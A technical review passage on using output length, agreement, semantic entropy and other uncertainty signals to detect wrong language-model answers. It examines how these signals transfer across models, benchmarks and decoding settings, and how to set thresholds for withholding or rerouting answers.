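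Claim-by-claim comparison still misses false claims that the samples repeat. Zheng and colleagues gave their models five different prompts for each photograph and recorded the invented objects in the descriptions. On average, about 70% of the mentions of invented objects had support from at least one other description of the same photograph.

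## Whether the signals carry over to other models, tasks and decoding settings

Most of the AUROCs so far describe one model answering one set of questions with fixed settings. After deployment, the provider may update the model, users may ask about different topics, or an operator may rewrite the prompt. A signal can still rank answers well after such a change even though the old threshold for flagging risky answers no longer works. The ranking can also reverse, so that correct answers tend to be scored as riskier than wrong ones.

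### From one model family to another

Althoubi used a weighted combination of six signals, called a "selector", to estimate the chance that an answer is right: agreement, output length, hedging, the entropy of the answer tokens, their log-probability, and a probe of the model's internal state. Althoubi fitted the weights on one model family's answers to MATH-500, then applied them to each family's answers on the other four benchmarks.

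The study measures the quality of these estimates by expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by their estimated chance of being right, and the error is the average gap between each group's average estimate and its actual accuracy, with larger groups counting for more. If answers rated at 90% are right only 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.3.

| Answers from | Selector fitted on | Calibration error | AUROC |
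|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 | 0.148 | 0.819 |
| Gemma 3 | Olmo 3 | 0.264 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.806 |
| Olmo 3 | Gemma 3 | 0.343 | 0.837 |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 | 0.097 | 0.870 |
| Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | 0.097 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | 0.142 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3 | Olmo 3 | 0.152 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.099 | 0.843 |

On Olmo's answers, the selector fitted on Gemma had a calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo. Its AUROC was only slightly lower, so it ranked the answers almost as well. But its probabilities were far off, so a rule such as "check anything below 80%" could flag far too many answers or far too few. Other transfers went better. For example, the selector fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo's answers as the one fitted on Olmo.

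Length may be part of the problem, because on MATH-500 the two Gemma models write about 800 tokens on average and the two Olmo models more than 5,000. If the selector kept Gemma's scale, it would treat almost every Olmo answer as unusually long and therefore risky. Rescaling length to the new model's mean and standard deviation would avoid this and requires no graded answers.

The spread in response lengths also needs a separate scale for each model, because a spread that is unusual for one model can be normal for another. For *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) drew ten responses to each prompt from each of 13 open models, using seven datasets of general instructions and programming tasks. The standard deviation of response length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and dataset. For responses averaging 300 tokens, that would be 21 to 135 tokens.

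Sometimes only a few of the ten responses got stuck in repetition. If nine responses have 200 tokens and the tenth repeats itself until it reaches the study's limit of 15,000, the length spread is about 4,700 tokens, whether or not the model can answer the question.

Fine-tuning a model can also change how much its answers vary in content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a base model with a version fine-tuned for reasoning and found that the fine-tuned version's outputs were 62% less diverse, as measured with text embeddings. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced diversity by only 11%, though the researchers also raised top-p, which probably offset part of the effect.

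### When a signal reverses

In Althoubi's selectors, the weight on answer log-probability was negative for all four models with reasoning on and positive for three of the four with reasoning off. For Qwen3 8B, it went from +0.129 with reasoning off to −0.176 with reasoning on, so turning reasoning on made a confident final answer count against correctness instead of for it. For Qwen3 32B, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on).

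Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning trace determines the answer before the model writes it. The probability of the answer tokens then reflects how strongly the trace implies that answer, and a trace may imply a wrong answer just as strongly as a right one.

However, a negative weight doesn't show that confident answers are usually wrong, because the selector also includes agreement. Suppose correctness has a correlation of 0.5 with agreement and 0.2 with log-probability, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. In a linear regression on both, log-probability gets a weight of

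(0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.16,

even though confident answers are more often right. The weights also have no confidence intervals, and with reasoning on, the 8B model gave only about 170 wrong answers in 4,000 samples on MATH-500. A more direct test would compare the AUROC of log-probability alone in the two modes.

The entropy of the answer tokens is clearer evidence of reversal because Althoubi reports its AUROC separately. On MATH-500, high entropy tended to accompany wrong answers for Qwen3 in both sizes and modes (AUROC 0.586 to 0.618), but right answers for all the Gemma and Olmo models (0.389 to 0.478). For Olmo 3 32B, the AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, so using high entropy to flag this model's wrong answers would work on AIME but do worse than guessing on MATH-500, although both are mathematics benchmarks.

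### From one benchmark to another

Output length was a weaker signal outside MATH-500 for all eight models Althoubi tested. The table shows the drop in AUROC for length and three other signals, with negative values where a signal improved.

| Model | Length | Agreement | Probe | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.039 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.042 | −0.146 |
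| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 0.161 | 0.100 | −0.084 | 0.000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 0.079 | −0.007 | −0.152 | −0.027 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 0.127 | 0.094 | 0.069 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.180 | 0.132 | 0.161 | −0.076 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.220 | 0.167 | 0.211 | −0.101 |

Length had the largest loss in six of the eight models and was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. The loss shows that length works unusually well on MATH-500, and length could have looked more portable if it had been tested first on a less favourable benchmark. Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study and attributes the loss to applying a signal fitted on one benchmark to others, but the only thing to fit with a token count is whether longer outputs indicate more or less uncertainty.

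For Gemma, the table probably understates the loss. About 7% of Gemma 3 12B's responses on GPQA Diamond gave an answer other than an option letter, such as a computed value. The grader marked these responses wrong, and they tended to be long, which made length look like a better signal on multiple-choice questions than it was.

A fixed length threshold would carry over even less well than the AUROC. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro, 9,458 on GPQA Diamond and 16,058 on AIME. A rule that flagged every output over 10,000 tokens would probably flag few MMLU-Pro answers and most AIME answers, even though 72% of the AIME answers were right.

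Combining signals didn't solve the problem. When the evaluation included MATH-500, the six-signal selector beat agreement alone by an average of 0.012 AUROC. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the average difference was −0.0003, and the selector did worse than agreement alone for five of the eight models.

### The ceiling that lucky guesses impose

Three-quarters of the problems outside MATH-500 were multiple-choice, where lucky guesses limit the AUROC of any signal. The ceiling given earlier, K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a, assumes that a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of success, for an overall accuracy of a. Known answers make up K/a of the right answers, and a perfect signal always ranks them as safer than wrong answers, which are all unlucky guesses. Lucky guesses make up the other (1 − K)c/a. The signal ranks them as safer than unlucky guesses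 only half the time, because the two look the same.

For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond, K is (0.386 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.181, which gives the ceiling of 0.735.

For this model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 on GPQA Diamond and 0.867 on MMLU-Pro, where the ten options make lucky guesses less likely and the ceiling is 0.980. Agreement covered 45% of the distance from 0.5 to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond and 76% on MMLU-Pro. The difference in ceilings explains part of the gap, but agreement was also a weaker signal on GPQA Diamond.

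The calculation assumes that the model never does worse than chance. Althoubi points out that partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options, would lower the ceiling. Misconceptions would raise it. Suppose Gemma knew 30% of the answers, guessed on 34.4% and confidently chose a wrong option on the remaining 35.6%. Its accuracy would still be 0.386, but only 22% of its right answers would be lucky, and a perfect signal could reach an AUROC of 0.95. Since models consistently repeat some wrong answers, 0.735 is better treated as an estimate than a strict limit.

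### What the settings do to length

The next table gives the expected effect of each setting on the three length scores. Any reasoning trace counts as part of the output.

| Change | Greedy length | Mean sampled length | Length spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | None | Up or down | Usually up |
| Lower top-p | None | Up or down | Usually down |
| Lower token limit | Down if the answer reaches it | Down if any sample reaches it | Never up |
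| Instruction to be brief | Usually down | Usually down | Usually down |
| Short worked examples | Usually down | Usually down | Down if the model follows the format |
| Lower reasoning effort | Usually down | Usually down | Probably down |

Temperature doesn't affect the greedy answer because it leaves the order of the tokens' probabilities unchanged. Its effect on sampled answers depends on how likely the model is to stop at each point. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it can remove unlikely continuations.

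Suppose a model gives a one-token answer and then stops with probability 0.9. Otherwise it adds a clause that brings the answer to 12 tokens. The greedy answer is always one token long, but the sampled answers change with the settings:

| Settings | Chance of stopping | Mean length | Length spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.90 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.81 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
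| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The length spread ranges from 0 to 4.3 tokens, although the model and its knowledge are the same in every row. If the model instead stopped early with probability 0.1, raising the temperature would shorten the average answer but still increase the spread.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Every length score in *The Illusion of Progress* had a higher mean AUROC when the prompt included five worked examples. Other detectors changed more. For Llama, length-normalised entropy rose from 0.617 to 0.759, moving from eighth to third among the study's nine scores, and perplexity overtook semantic entropy to become the best. A detector chosen using one prompt could therefore be a poor choice for the other.

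The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer length, because the examples also made Llama refuse more questions, which changed which answers counted as errors. An instruction alone also doesn't reliably control length. Both prompts included an instruction to give the briefest possible answer, but the models often gave longer ones.

### Temperature

Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, ran a better-controlled test on four models and four question sets. They graded one answer per question, drawn at temperature 0.1, and measured uncertainty from five other samples at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Changing the temperature of those samples therefore couldn't change which answers were wrong.

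The best temperature for semantic entropy varied by model and question set. For Falcon 40B it was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, while for Falcon 7B it was 1.0 on TriviaQA. The researchers therefore propose drawing each of the five samples at a different temperature. On average, this lost 3.77% of the AUROC achieved with the best single temperature for each case. A temperature chosen because it worked well on other models and datasets lost 5.34%, and a randomly chosen one lost 5.85%.

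These differences are small. If the best temperature gave an AUROC of 0.80, the mixture would give about 0.77 and a random choice about 0.75. The true loss in AUROC from a random choice is probably smaller still, because the researchers picked the best temperature using the test results, so part of its lead is due to chance.

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, also found no single best temperature. They measured how much ten samples differed in meaning from the greedy answer, at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7, on 500 questions from each of two datasets. The best temperatures on the two datasets were 1.0 and 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, and 1.2 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. They weighted the samples to compensate for the change in temperature, so these figures may not apply to ordinary unweighted samples.

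At low temperatures, samples may differ too little to reveal uncertainty. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) reports that lowering the temperature to 0.5 made uncertainty harder to estimate, and its methods aren't expected to work at all at very low temperatures. High temperatures can make the text incoherent, and variation between incoherent outputs is weak evidence of what a model knows. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), scores collapsed on every task at temperature 1.5 when the models sampled from all tokens or from a fixed number of the most probable ones.

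The effect isn't always clear between these extremes. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) checks whether a model's uncertainty about the answer falls at every step of its reasoning. Accuracy was higher on problems where it did, by 23.1 points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 problems, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the figures don't establish a trend with temperature.

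One can fit the temperature to data instead of using a conventional value. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that fixed temperatures gave poorly calibrated confidence in an answer's meaning. Fitting a single temperature improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

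None of these experiments measures length spread. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) reports mean output length at each temperature, which doesn't show how much lengths vary. There appears to be no controlled test of how temperature affects length spread as a sign of error. The design used by Cecere's group would work for such a test if it also recorded the length of each sample.

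Variation across outputs means something different with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step, than with random sampling. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, 30% to 50% of random samples repeated an earlier one when the greedy answer had two to four tokens. Beam search always returns different texts, even when the model is almost certain of one of them. The researchers therefore weight each text by its probability, and length variation would need the same weighting.

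### Brevity, reasoning effort and token limits

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how instructions change the length of reasoning traces. Telling Qwen3 14B to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens shortened its traces by 12% to 17%. The size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace length was 3,740.5 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384.

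An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early answer had a larger effect, cutting the median trace on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679. A rule that flagged traces over 1,000 tokens would have flagged more than half of them without the instruction and fewer than half with it. When the researchers stopped every trace at 512 tokens, accuracy was 3.8 points higher with the instruction, so the traces weren't shorter just because the model did less work on the problem.

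Mixing effort settings could reverse the relationship between length and error. When gpt-oss finished reasoning at low or medium effort, its answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers forced from high-effort runs stopped at the same number of tokens. However, high-effort runs could reach higher final accuracy if allowed to finish. Long traces in a mixed collection could therefore come mostly from the more accurate setting, even if longer traces are associated with more errors within each setting.

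The same token limit can distort length scores on one benchmark and hardly affect them on another, because the share of outputs it cuts off varies by task. In Althoubi's study, a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of outputs on MATH-500 for every model, but up to 11.4% on AIME.

### Other languages

The evidence on transfer across languages comes from detectors that use a model's internal state and token probabilities. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained such detectors for six models on questions about common misconceptions, in English or in Arabic translation, and tested each detector in the other language. For all six models, these detectors performed worse than detectors trained and tested in the same language.

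Detection was sometimes easier in Arabic than in English. When training and testing used the same language, the AUROC for Ministral 8B was 0.794 in Arabic and 0.715 in English. Token probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic, which the researchers attribute to its complex word forms. They therefore rescaled the features separately for each language before testing a detector trained in one language on the other.

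The study doesn't test output length, but length would probably need similar treatment, since the same answer can take a different number of tokens in each language. One option is to flag the longest 20% of answers in each language. This adjusts for the difference in token counts, but it flags the same share of answers in every language, even if the model makes twice as many errors in one as in another.

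### Checking a signal again after a change

1. Record the model version, prompt, language, temperature, top-p, token limit, effort setting and number of samples. A change to any of these calls for a new check.
2. Collect a few hundred questions like those the system will receive. If the old setup is still available, run both setups on the same questions.
3. Compare typical lengths and length spreads before grading anything. A large shift means that the old thresholds no longer apply.
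4. Grade the greedy answers with a method that doesn't penalise length, and check some of the grades by hand. Label refusals, cut-off outputs and unreadable answers separately.
5. Compute the AUROC of each signal with a confidence interval, and check that it is above 0.5. With 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04. That is enough to detect a reversal but not a drop of 0.05. For multiple-choice questions, estimate the guessing ceiling too.
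6. Choose a new threshold using half of the graded questions. On the other half, count how many errors it catches and how many right answers it flags.

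## Using the signals to withhold, check or reroute answers

An operator can withhold the answers that a score marks as risky, have someone check them, or pass the questions to another model. How much this helps depends on how common errors are and how serious they are, and AUROC doesn't account for either.

### What a flag catches and what it costs

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If a signal flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it flags 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones, so 43% of the flagged answers are wrong.

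If the operator withholds all 280, users see 720 answers, 80 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 11%, but users lose 160 right answers. If people check the 280 instead, they find 120 errors, compared with about 56 in a random batch of the same size.

Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures the value of a policy as

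U = [(1 − τ)C − τE] / N,

where C is the number of right answers given, E the number of wrong answers given and N the number of questions. A withheld answer counts as zero. At τ = 0.8, a wrong answer costs four times as much as a right one earns. A set of answers is worth giving only if the share of right ones exceeds τ.

In the example, 57% of flagged answers and 89% of unflagged ones are right, so the flag is useful only if τ is between 0.57 and 0.89. If τ is lower, the operator should ignore the flag and give every answer. If τ is higher, the penalty for a wrong answer is more than eight times the reward for a right one, and the model shouldn't answer at all.

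If scores for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spreads, this flag would need an AUROC of about 0.78. The table compares it with a weaker and a stronger signal, each with a threshold that flags 160 right answers:

| AUROC | Wrong answers flagged, of 200 | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Error rate after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 83 | 34% | 15.5% |
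| 0.78 | 120 | 43% | 11.1% |
| 0.85 | 147 | 48% | 7.6% |

The length of the greedy output had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 for the same model on TriviaQA. These figures are rough because real output lengths are skewed.

### Choosing the threshold

Researchers call withholding uncertain answers selective prediction, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines its two main measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers when every error counts equally. A stricter threshold on the uncertainty score lowers coverage and, if the score tends to flag wrong answers, lowers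 selective risk too.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, start from a target error rate. They grade answers to a separate calibration set and choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions within the target. This tends to underestimate the error rate on new questions, because it favours thresholds where errors happened to be rare in the calibration set.

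Small calibration sets make the estimated error rate noisy. Phillips's group used about 150 questions for each model and dataset. If 100 of them pass the threshold and 10 of those are wrong, the estimated error rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Strict targets need more data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 answers with no errors.

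Some target error rates can't be met with any threshold, however much data the operator has. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and 50 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that allows any answers allows all 500, so the error rate is 10%. Phillips and colleagues found many right and wrong answers with zero entropy for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, as expected from a model that sometimes repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Length spread has the same problem when a fixed format makes it zero for most questions.

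*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports this limit in a test that replaced the passage containing the evidence for each question. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the system answered 3.6% to 7.6% of the altered prompts under the paper's own rule. With semantic entropy, it still answered most of them, and no threshold could bring the share that low.

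### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra answers per question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer or trace | None | None |
| Average log-probability | None | Token probabilities |
| Probe of the internal state | None | Access to the model's activations and graded answers for training |
| Length spread | About ten | None |
| Semantic entropy | About ten | A model to compare meanings |

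Devic and colleagues point out that using trace length doesn't require changing the prompt, whereas getting stated confidence does. Measuring length spread takes almost as much compute as semantic entropy, because generating the samples usually takes most of it. Ten short answers form only 45 pairs, which a small model can compare. Since length spread also gives worse results on short answers, there is little reason to prefer it to semantic entropy once the samples exist.

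A probe can save more computation than length can, because length is known only after the model has finished answering. Phillips's group read the model's internal state just before it started generating an answer, so a system could use their probe to decline a question at that point.

The operator may not need every sample either. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong 60.3% of the time in both cases.

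### Passing questions to another model

Rerouting increases the number of right answers only if the second model does better than the first on the flagged questions. In the invented case, the first model gets 57% of them right. A second model that gets 70% right would raise the total from 800 right answers to 836, but one that gets 50% right would lower it to 780. Flagged questions are probably harder than average, so the second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

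An early cascade used answer length to decide. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, the 2024 study of verbosity compensation, Zhang and colleagues passed any question that drew a verbose answer (more than three tokens) to a stronger model. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16.16% of the final answers were verbose on average, fewer than for either model alone. (The abstract gives this figure for questions about research papers, where the table has 16.60%.)

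A final answer is verbose only if both models write too much, so this drop isn't evidence of better accuracy. At equal cost, routing by verbosity also achieved higher F1 scores than random routing for all three pairs of models in the study. But replacing a wordy right answer with a short one would raise F1 even if the content was no better.

Ding tested routing by agreement, with disagreement among a cheaper model's samples sending the question to a more expensive one:

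| Policy | Majority answers right |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Random routing, best result | 34% |
| Routing by agreement, best result | 36% |
| Perfect routing | 44% |

The paper labels these as GPQA results, but they are much closer to averages over GPQA and AIME. Routing by agreement scored two points higher than random routing but four points lower than the middle model alone. The cascade sent the hard questions to GPT-4.1, which was less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini in this study. The result therefore depends on the choice of models as well as the signal, and comparing only with random routing would have hidden this problem.

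### Weighted votes

An operator who draws several samples can also use their confidence scores to choose which answer to give. Majority voting counts every sample equally, while confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to samples with higher confidence. Suppose five of eight samples answer 12, each with a confidence of 0.8, and three answer 15, each with 0.95. Adding up the confidences gives 4.0 for 12 and 2.85 for 15, so 12 still wins. If each vote instead has a weight of e^(c/T), where c is the confidence and T is 0.1, a vote for 15 counts about 4.5 times as much as a vote for 12, and 15 wins.

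Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks, using eight samples per problem. Six methods used one signal each, including length, and the seventh combined them. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other cases where they differed, weighting would add about 0.2 percentage points to accuracy.

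Some of the agreement was inevitable, because weighting votes by how many samples share an answer can't overturn a majority. Leaving out the 40 of 280 comparisons that used this weighting lowers the share of identical choices to 98.2%. The tests also had little power where the two votes almost never differed, so they don't rule out small gains.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, did find gains in larger tests, with nine models and four datasets of 1,320 to 5,761 questions. They asked the model whether each of its answers was correct and used the probability it gave to "correct" to set that answer's weight. Ten weighted samples matched the accuracy of 18.6 unweighted ones, or 46% fewer samples. At equal sample sizes, though, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, a gain that could easily go undetected on Althoubi's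 benchmarks of 83 to 500 problems.

Rescaling the weights also helped. Taubenfeld's group saved 46% with the exponential step in the example above and 32% without it. Their check adds about 20 input tokens and one output token per sample. Some other weighted voting methods call a separate model for every sample. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) reduced these calls by first filtering out redundant traces, which cut total token use by 47%.

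Althoubi tested weighting but not filtering, and length may work better as a filter. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 responses per question from four reasoning models. On 90 competition problems, the 670-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 83.3% of the time when they took the shortest trace, 78.2% with a random one and 58.9% with the longest. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because the compared traces answer the same question. On GPQA Diamond, however, the shortest trace did no better than a random one for this model (75.8% against 76.2%).

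The researchers also stopped all runs once three had finished and took a vote among those three. This beat full majority voting at every compute budget on the mathematics problems and was up to 33% faster. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that the shortest response typically beat a random one, but majority voting often did best.

### Why votes don't settle withholding

Confidence scores that don't help in choosing between answers to the same question can still help in deciding which questions to leave unanswered. Taubenfeld's group illustrate this with a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. Its confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. Weighting a vote by these scores can't change the result, because all the answers to a question have the same score. But if half the questions are hard, withholding the low-confidence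 answers cuts the error rate among the answers given from 50% to 5%.

Conversely, a signal might pick out the better of two answers to a question without showing whether either is reliable enough to give. So neither Althoubi's failed votes nor Hassid's successful ones establish how well a signal works for withholding answers.

Althoubi's six-signal combination is more relevant, because its AUROC compares answers across questions. On new benchmarks, it did no better than agreement alone on average. AUROC rose by 0.014 to 0.030 for three of the four models with reasoning on, but fell by 0.002 to 0.039 for all four without reasoning. With so few models, this pattern could be chance, but either way an operator couldn't count on the combination to help with new questions.

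### Results on withholding answers

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared setting a threshold on a score with training models to abstain, using three models and three sets of factual questions. For each trained model, they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

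Using semantic entropy to decide which answers to withhold worked well on TriviaQA. When Qwen2.5 7B answered 73% of the questions, 22.1% of its answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 12.0% when it answered 56% of them and 8.5% when it answered 49%. More than half of the additional answers withheld between 73% and 56% were wrong. On PopQA, where the model could answer far fewer questions correctly, 24.5% of its answers were wrong even when it answered only 15% of the questions.

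Averaged over all nine combinations, 84.6% of the answers that semantic entropy withheld were wrong, compared with 59.5% for average log-probability. The figure was 84.3% for TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalises abstaining. At equal coverage, TruthRL had a lower error rate than semantic entropy (26.9% against 31.3%) because its training also improved the answers.

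Training the model only for accuracy and then applying semantic entropy nearly closed this gap, with an error rate of 27.4%. A probe fitted to the newly trained model did slightly better than TruthRL, at 26.0%. An operator can also change coverage at any time by moving the threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards barely changed its coverage.

Training for accuracy sometimes made the scores less useful for identifying the model's safest answers. When Qwen2.5 7B answered only the 14.7% of Natural Questions with the lowest semantic entropy, its error rate was 19.8% before training and 36.9% after, even though its overall accuracy had improved.

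Phillips and colleagues tested whether thresholds set for a target error rate achieve it. For targets between 5% and 30%, the error rate with semantic entropy differed from the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 11 on biomedical questions. They report that adding a probe generally helps. Their full results support this for average log-probability, where the gap shrank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but for semantic entropy it shrank in only 5.

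Neither study tested output length. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) comes closer, because it compares summed log-probability, which depends on length, with average log-probability, which divides the sum by length. When Qwen 7B answered 80% of the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, its error rate was 37.5% with the sum and 44.4% with the average. Length may have helped here, but whoever wrote the answer options determined their length, so it doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty.

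The same paper also had the model verify its own answers. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, this let Qwen 7B answer 46.3% of questions at a 10% error rate, while using average log-probability let it answer only 0.9% at the same error rate. On TruthfulQA, self-verification did worse than the sum. There is still no comparable test of whether length spread helps a system decide which answers to withhold.

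### Models told or trained to be brief

A length threshold chosen before a model is trained to be brief won't suit it afterwards. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to reason more briefly, which shortened its responses on GPQA Diamond and AIME by about 25% to 32% while keeping accuracy on most datasets. If every response shrank by the same proportion, the AUROC would stay the same, but if wrong answers shrank more than right ones, length would become a weaker signal. The paper doesn't test which happened.

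Telling a model to be brief can also make its answers less complete. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave models a stored note that the user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of those items fell from 96% to 89%. A rule that trusted short answers would favour the ones with more omissions, even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

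A hard limit on reply length can prevent a model from correcting itself. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Qwen3 4B answered questions and then replied to a user who challenged the answer. It corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when the reply was limited to 96 tokens, compared with 43.2% when the limit was 1,024. At a limit of 256 tokens, the model corrected 46.7% of wrong answers when its reply finished and 19.3% when it hit the limit. An operator who limits reply length to save money should therefore flag replies that reach the limit.
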